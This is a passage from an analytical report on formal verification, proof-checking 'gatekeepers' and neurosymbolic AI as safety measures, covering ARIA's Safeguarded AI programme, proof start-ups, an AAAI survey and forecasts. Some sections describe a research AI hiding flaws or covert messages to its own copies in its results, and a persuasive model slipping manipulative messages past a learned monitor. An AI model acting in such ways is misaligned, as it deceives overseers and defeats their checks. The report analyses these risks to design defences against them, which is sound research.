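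The title of that paper overstates its theorem. A verifier that rejects every program submitted without a proof can block everything the specification counts as dangerous, but it will also reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, suggest that most of the troublesome cases are deliberately constructed. An agent that needs approval for its code can write code whose properties are easy to prove.

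Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the framework, had earlier proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't know what much human genetic material does. Omohundro replied that they had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else.

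*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions both machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires only a list, and an AI that verifies that the risk from any given sequence stays below a fixed limit, which requires biological knowledge we don't have. A list of approved sequences is usable now, but it would block a great deal of legitimate research, since researchers often order sequences that no one has made before. A list of forbidden sequences would block less research but miss anything new. Cautious tests like Ammann's might eventually handle some sequences on neither list, but nobody knows how to specify "harmless to people" for an arbitrary sequence.

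Suppose a chatbot persuades a lonely customer to buy an expensive kettle. Whether it manipulated her depends on what she believed, what she would have decided with better information, and whether the pressure was fair. A specification that forbids manipulation would need to define all three formally, and the world model would need to include her mind. Requiring the chatbot never to say anything it believes to be manipulative doesn't help much, because no one can reliably read a neural network's beliefs.

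Dalrymple and colleagues would allow logical specifications to contain learned parts. A developer could train a network to recognise manipulation and prove that the system never sends a message the network flags. The proof would be sound, but it would establish only that the network hadn't flagged the messages sent, and a persuasive model might learn to write manipulative messages that the network misses. Simple limits, such as a ban on contacting customers who haven't asked for help, are easy to specify and reduce the opportunities for manipulation without requiring a definition of it.

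**Sabotage hidden in research.** An AI that does research could hide a flaw in its results, or a message to another copy of itself. If the result is a theorem or a fully specified program, a verifier can catch an error. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, to limit hidden messages. For example, a full specification for sorting a list allows only one correct output. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

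Most research doesn't have a single correct answer. An AI could make a flawed safety method look good by testing it on easy cases and leaving out the experiment that would have exposed the flaw, while reporting every number accurately. A program could confirm that the averages in the report follow from the raw data, but to find the sabotage, a reviewer would have to notice that an experiment was missing.

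## Research spending and published forecasts

The British government is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a research programme set up to put these proposals into practice. Its leaders have changed the plan considerably since 2024, and their reasons are useful evidence of what well-informed people now expect from proofs and verifiers. Investors' choices and published forecasts are also evidence. All of this needs to be interpreted with some care, because a funder can sensibly back a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, and most forecasters lose little by being wrong.

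### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under the original plan, some teams would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, while a non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools well. Other teams would then try the results on energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes that these demonstrations were also meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an AI's output only if it comes with a verified guarantee. If leading developers had adopted that rule, the reliance claim would be true.

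In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning track, after paying teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had exceeded expectations too. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner, because he now expected many of the capabilities he was about to fund to "come online soon by default". One of them asked why they didn't just stop, and ARIA cancelled the track soon afterwards.

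Dalrymple's change of plan supports the premise that models will keep improving, since he had planned £18 million of work on the assumption that they would improve more slowly. He stopped paying for the neural half of the system because AI companies were building it anyway, and put the money into the symbolic half, so the change isn't evidence against symbolic checkers. It mildly supports the reliance claim, because a guarantee is more practical if ordinary models can write the proofs. It barely affects the presence claim, which much simpler components can satisfy.

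Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models with the tools, which ARIA plans to release as open source. A proof checker is harder for a model to fool than a set of tests. But if companies used the tools only in training, the programme would influence frontier developers without making their products hybrid.

In early 2026 ARIA also changed the applications, cancelling a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Existing projects could finish, including a study of how AI might help drug companies manage their supply chains. The original aim was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was far less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. According to Ammann's programme page, rapid progress had since falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That matters because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't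 get an equally capable model without one. The change somewhat weakens the reliance claim, since a single developer could still prove something important about its own agent but would have less reason to do so.

Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 confirms that the £18 million went into tools. It also states that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. Of all the changes, this one is the clearest evidence against the reliance claim, and it comes from people who know the approach well and want it to succeed. But it is a judgment about whether governments and companies will agree, not about whether the proofs would work.

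The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann's current call for proposals offers funding for security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a partner organisation attacks each verified system. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their signals used to travel along dedicated wires but now often cross the internet. Such a firewall would help protect the public from attackers who use AI, but it wouldn't restrict what an AI agent does. This work would support the contribution or reliance claim only if a developer built something similar into its own agent, such as a sandbox with a proof that no data can leave it.

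The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important uses to come later, from other organisations. A leading developer would have about three years after the programme ends to build its safety case on such tools if the reliance claim is to be true at the end of 2030. Ammann also lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030", because how much agents can help with proofs depends on how reliable they are. The programme therefore still needs ordinary training to go fairly well.

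### Money for proofs and money for models

Private investors have put several times as much as ARIA into AI that writes proofs. The start-up Harmonic raised $75 million and then $100 million in its first two main rounds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It announced another $120 million in November 2025, at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Its competitor Axiom raised $64 million in October 2025, according to Sacra's *Axiom Math*, and $200 million more in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

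The table sets these sums beside the reported cost of one family of frontier models.

| Recipient | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million | Mathematical reasoning, checked in Lean |
| Axiom | $264 million | Proofs in mathematics, and checks on AI-written code |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million (roughly $80 million) | Proof tools and verified security software |
| Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models | $10 billion | General-purpose AI |

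Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, takes the last figure in the table from a report on social media. If it is roughly right, one family of models cost about 16 times as much as the other three recipients have received in total. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 (collected in *2025 in AI predictions*). At $200 billion, one cluster would cost about 300 times the combined funding of Harmonic, Axiom and Safeguarded AI.

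The $640 million or so for those three is a minimum for spending on formal reasoning, because the large AI companies do a lot of it too. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, and Amazon has its own system for checking a chatbot's statements against a policy. OpenAI's October 2026 collection contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes in summarising press coverage. It is hard to put a price on this work when the same general-purpose model writes proofs, emails and computer games. A full count would also include American public money from the Energy Department and from DARPA, the military research agency behind HACMS. (Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.)

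Comparing spending on hybrids with training costs makes hybrids' prospects look worse than they are. Money spent on training also pays for proof-writing, which is why Dalrymple could cancel his own track. The components that would make the presence claim true cost very little. A developer could get excellent permission rules for a thousandth of its budget.

The reliance claim is different because it depends on funding for world models and specifications that suit a general-purpose agent, and hardly any of the money in the table is for that. Funding for Harmonic, Axiom and Safeguarded AI mostly goes to proofs about mathematics or software. Peer-reviewed journals have published Axiom's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), but finding a correct proof doesn't make a system safe.

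Checking code is more directly relevant to safety. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes Axiom's plan to verify the large volume of code that other companies' AI systems write. If a leading coding agent had to pass its work through such a verifier, this could prevent some serious security flaws and so support the contribution claim. But investors can make money from Axiom without such a requirement, because customers could buy the verifier separately.

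Harmonic also claims more in its announcement than the technology justifies. It describes a model that "eliminates hallucinations" by using Lean. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the customer's question.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million track, which came closest to funding AI that was itself proven safe. The track would have trained models to work inside the gatekeeper.

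### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The 475 respondents came mainly from universities (67%) and corporate research (19%), and about a fifth were students. The best-known result is that 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

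Press coverage has since narrowed that wording. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, limits it to language models, and Scientific American took it to be about neural networks alone. The phrase "current AI approaches" is broader than either. In early 2025 it could have included AlphaProof, which combined a neural network with Lean, so a respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough without thinking the missing part was symbolic. The question also had no deadline, so nobody can ever score the answers as wrong.

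A second question asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% answered 50% or more. Only slightly over 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. The question also didn't specify whether the percentage was a share of the code, the computation or the ideas, and a system like Claude Code would get a very different score on each.

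The detailed figures make the majority look weaker. Of those who answered, 24.8% chose 75% or more and 38.2% chose 25% or less. The other 37% fell in between, and if the options went up in steps of 25 percentage points, as these figures suggest, they all chose exactly 50%. People often pick the middle option when they aren't sure what a question means. Among respondents who didn't pick it, more expected a small symbolic share than a large one.

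The survey also asked how to make AI trustworthy, which is closer to safety. New neural architectures got the most support, with 77% rating them important or very important, compared with 70% for getting models to describe their reasoning and 61% for replacing neural networks with models that people can understand. On factual accuracy, 70% wanted more research on external fact-checking tools. These answers suggest that researchers want both better networks and outside checks, which is roughly what companies have built since. About 60% disagreed that either trustworthiness or factual accuracy would soon be solved.

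### Predictions that are hard to lose

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted with medium confidence that "Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent" that year. That December, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that neurosymbolic AI was "starting to rise", a weaker claim that leaves unclear whether he thought his prediction had come true. He also predicted that work on neurosymbolic AI would "escalate" in 2026.

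Four months later, Marcus counted Claude Code as neurosymbolic. He hadn't specified which definition of the term he meant in his 2025 prediction. If it included tools like Claude Code, the prediction was almost certain to come true, because coding agents were spreading fast and ChatGPT had included Code Interpreter, which he also counts, since 2023. The prediction may well have failed if the term covered only systems that use logic to reason about their knowledge.

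The answer to a related forecasting question, Metaculus' *Will neurosymbolic AI see a substantial increase in visibility* (2025), would also depend more on the definition of "neurosymbolic" than on anything that happened in 2025. The question came from a community set up around Marcus's forecasts. It opened on 5 January 2025 with no forecasts entered, and was due to resolve on 2 January 2026. It asked whether the field would have "a substantial increase in visibility, research activity, and adoption" during the year. The headline question requires all three increases. Someone who counts every coding agent as neurosymbolic could easily find all three in 2025, whereas someone who counts only logical reasoning systems might find none.

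People also describe the same events in opposite ways afterwards. Two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasised how much it owed to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, and to Lean's library of more than two million lines. Torres records that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had titled his own post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from critics who thought that language models only recombine text they have seen.

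Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and they differ on how much Claude, Alpöge and Lean each contributed. To find out, someone would have to give Claude the same months of guidance without letting it run Lean while it worked, and nobody has reported doing so.

Marcus expects the success to spread slowly, because formal verification is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. This counts against the strongest version of the case for hybrids. If he is right, there is reason to doubt that developers will soon rely on a proof to establish that a general-purpose agent is safe.

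Both sides can also cite ARIA's change of plan as support. Marcus has argued that symbolic methods deserve a larger share of investment, and ARIA moved £18 million towards them. But it did so because neural models had improved faster than expected, which is what believers in scaling had predicted.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

More precise predictions are easier to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* scored a selection of predictions whose deadlines had passed by the end of that year.

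| Forecaster | Prediction | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False |
| Victor Taelin, 2024 | His company will have AI that proves theorems as well as he does by the end of 2025 | False |
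| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system will solve more than four tasks from an agreed list by the end of 2025 | Correct |

Most of these forecasters expected too much too soon. Marcus was right about a question he could have got wrong. The reviewer warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists, so the sample isn't a fair test of forecasters in general.

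The next year, forecasters made a large error in the other direction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, arrived less than eleven months after McLau's deadline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. On closely related questions, one forecast was about a year too early and another about nine years too late. Anyone forecasting AI for 2030 or 2035 should probably allow for errors of that size.

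Forecasters have done better with numerical questions about the near future. In a survey at the end of 2024, they predicted scores on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were mostly accurate. One participant, who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The benchmark questions worked because everyone could agree on the answers, though benchmark scores are also easier to predict than how companies will design their products.

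A forecast with a definite date is still hard to check if the event is vague. In 2025 Dalrymple guessed that the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms "will probably be closed" by December 2026. He could now cite METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic as support. A sceptic could answer that people still direct the research, and the forecast's wording doesn't settle who is right.

### Forecasts that come close to the safety question

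None of these forecasts addresses whether symbolic components will make leading AI systems safer. The survey the blogger took had four questions about categories of dangerous capability in OpenAI's safety framework, such as hacking. A model's score in those categories indicates how much protection people might need, but not whether that protection will be a rule engine, a model judge or better training.

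Forecasts about 2030s technology mostly concern what will be inside the model. Sutton has said that large language models won't represent the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade". Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, expects no new trends by 2035 beyond transformers, larger training runs, reasoning, and work with images and sound. If McGrew is right, developers seem unlikely to merge logic and networks inside the model by then, but they could still surround it with permission rules.

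One Metaculus forecast bears on a condition for the reliance claim. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 90% chance that before 2030 AI would be able to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a program can verify. The question was listed beside *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Progress since then makes the forecast look reasonable. Reliable translation of mathematics would help with specifications for software and perhaps for machines, but much less with manipulation or hidden sabotage, where nobody has a precise statement to translate.

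Newer expert forecasts are mostly about AI's effects. For example, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030, and the share of working hours that involve AI to rise from 2% to 18%. Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, made a forecast closer to this report's question. He gave 70% odds that people would not solve the problem of steering AI within five years, but he didn't predict which methods would work.

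Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, ask whether people can formally verify that an AI system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". Russell presumably doesn't think verification is hopeless, since he had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* the year before. But the chapter lists the question among the field's research challenges and gives no probability.
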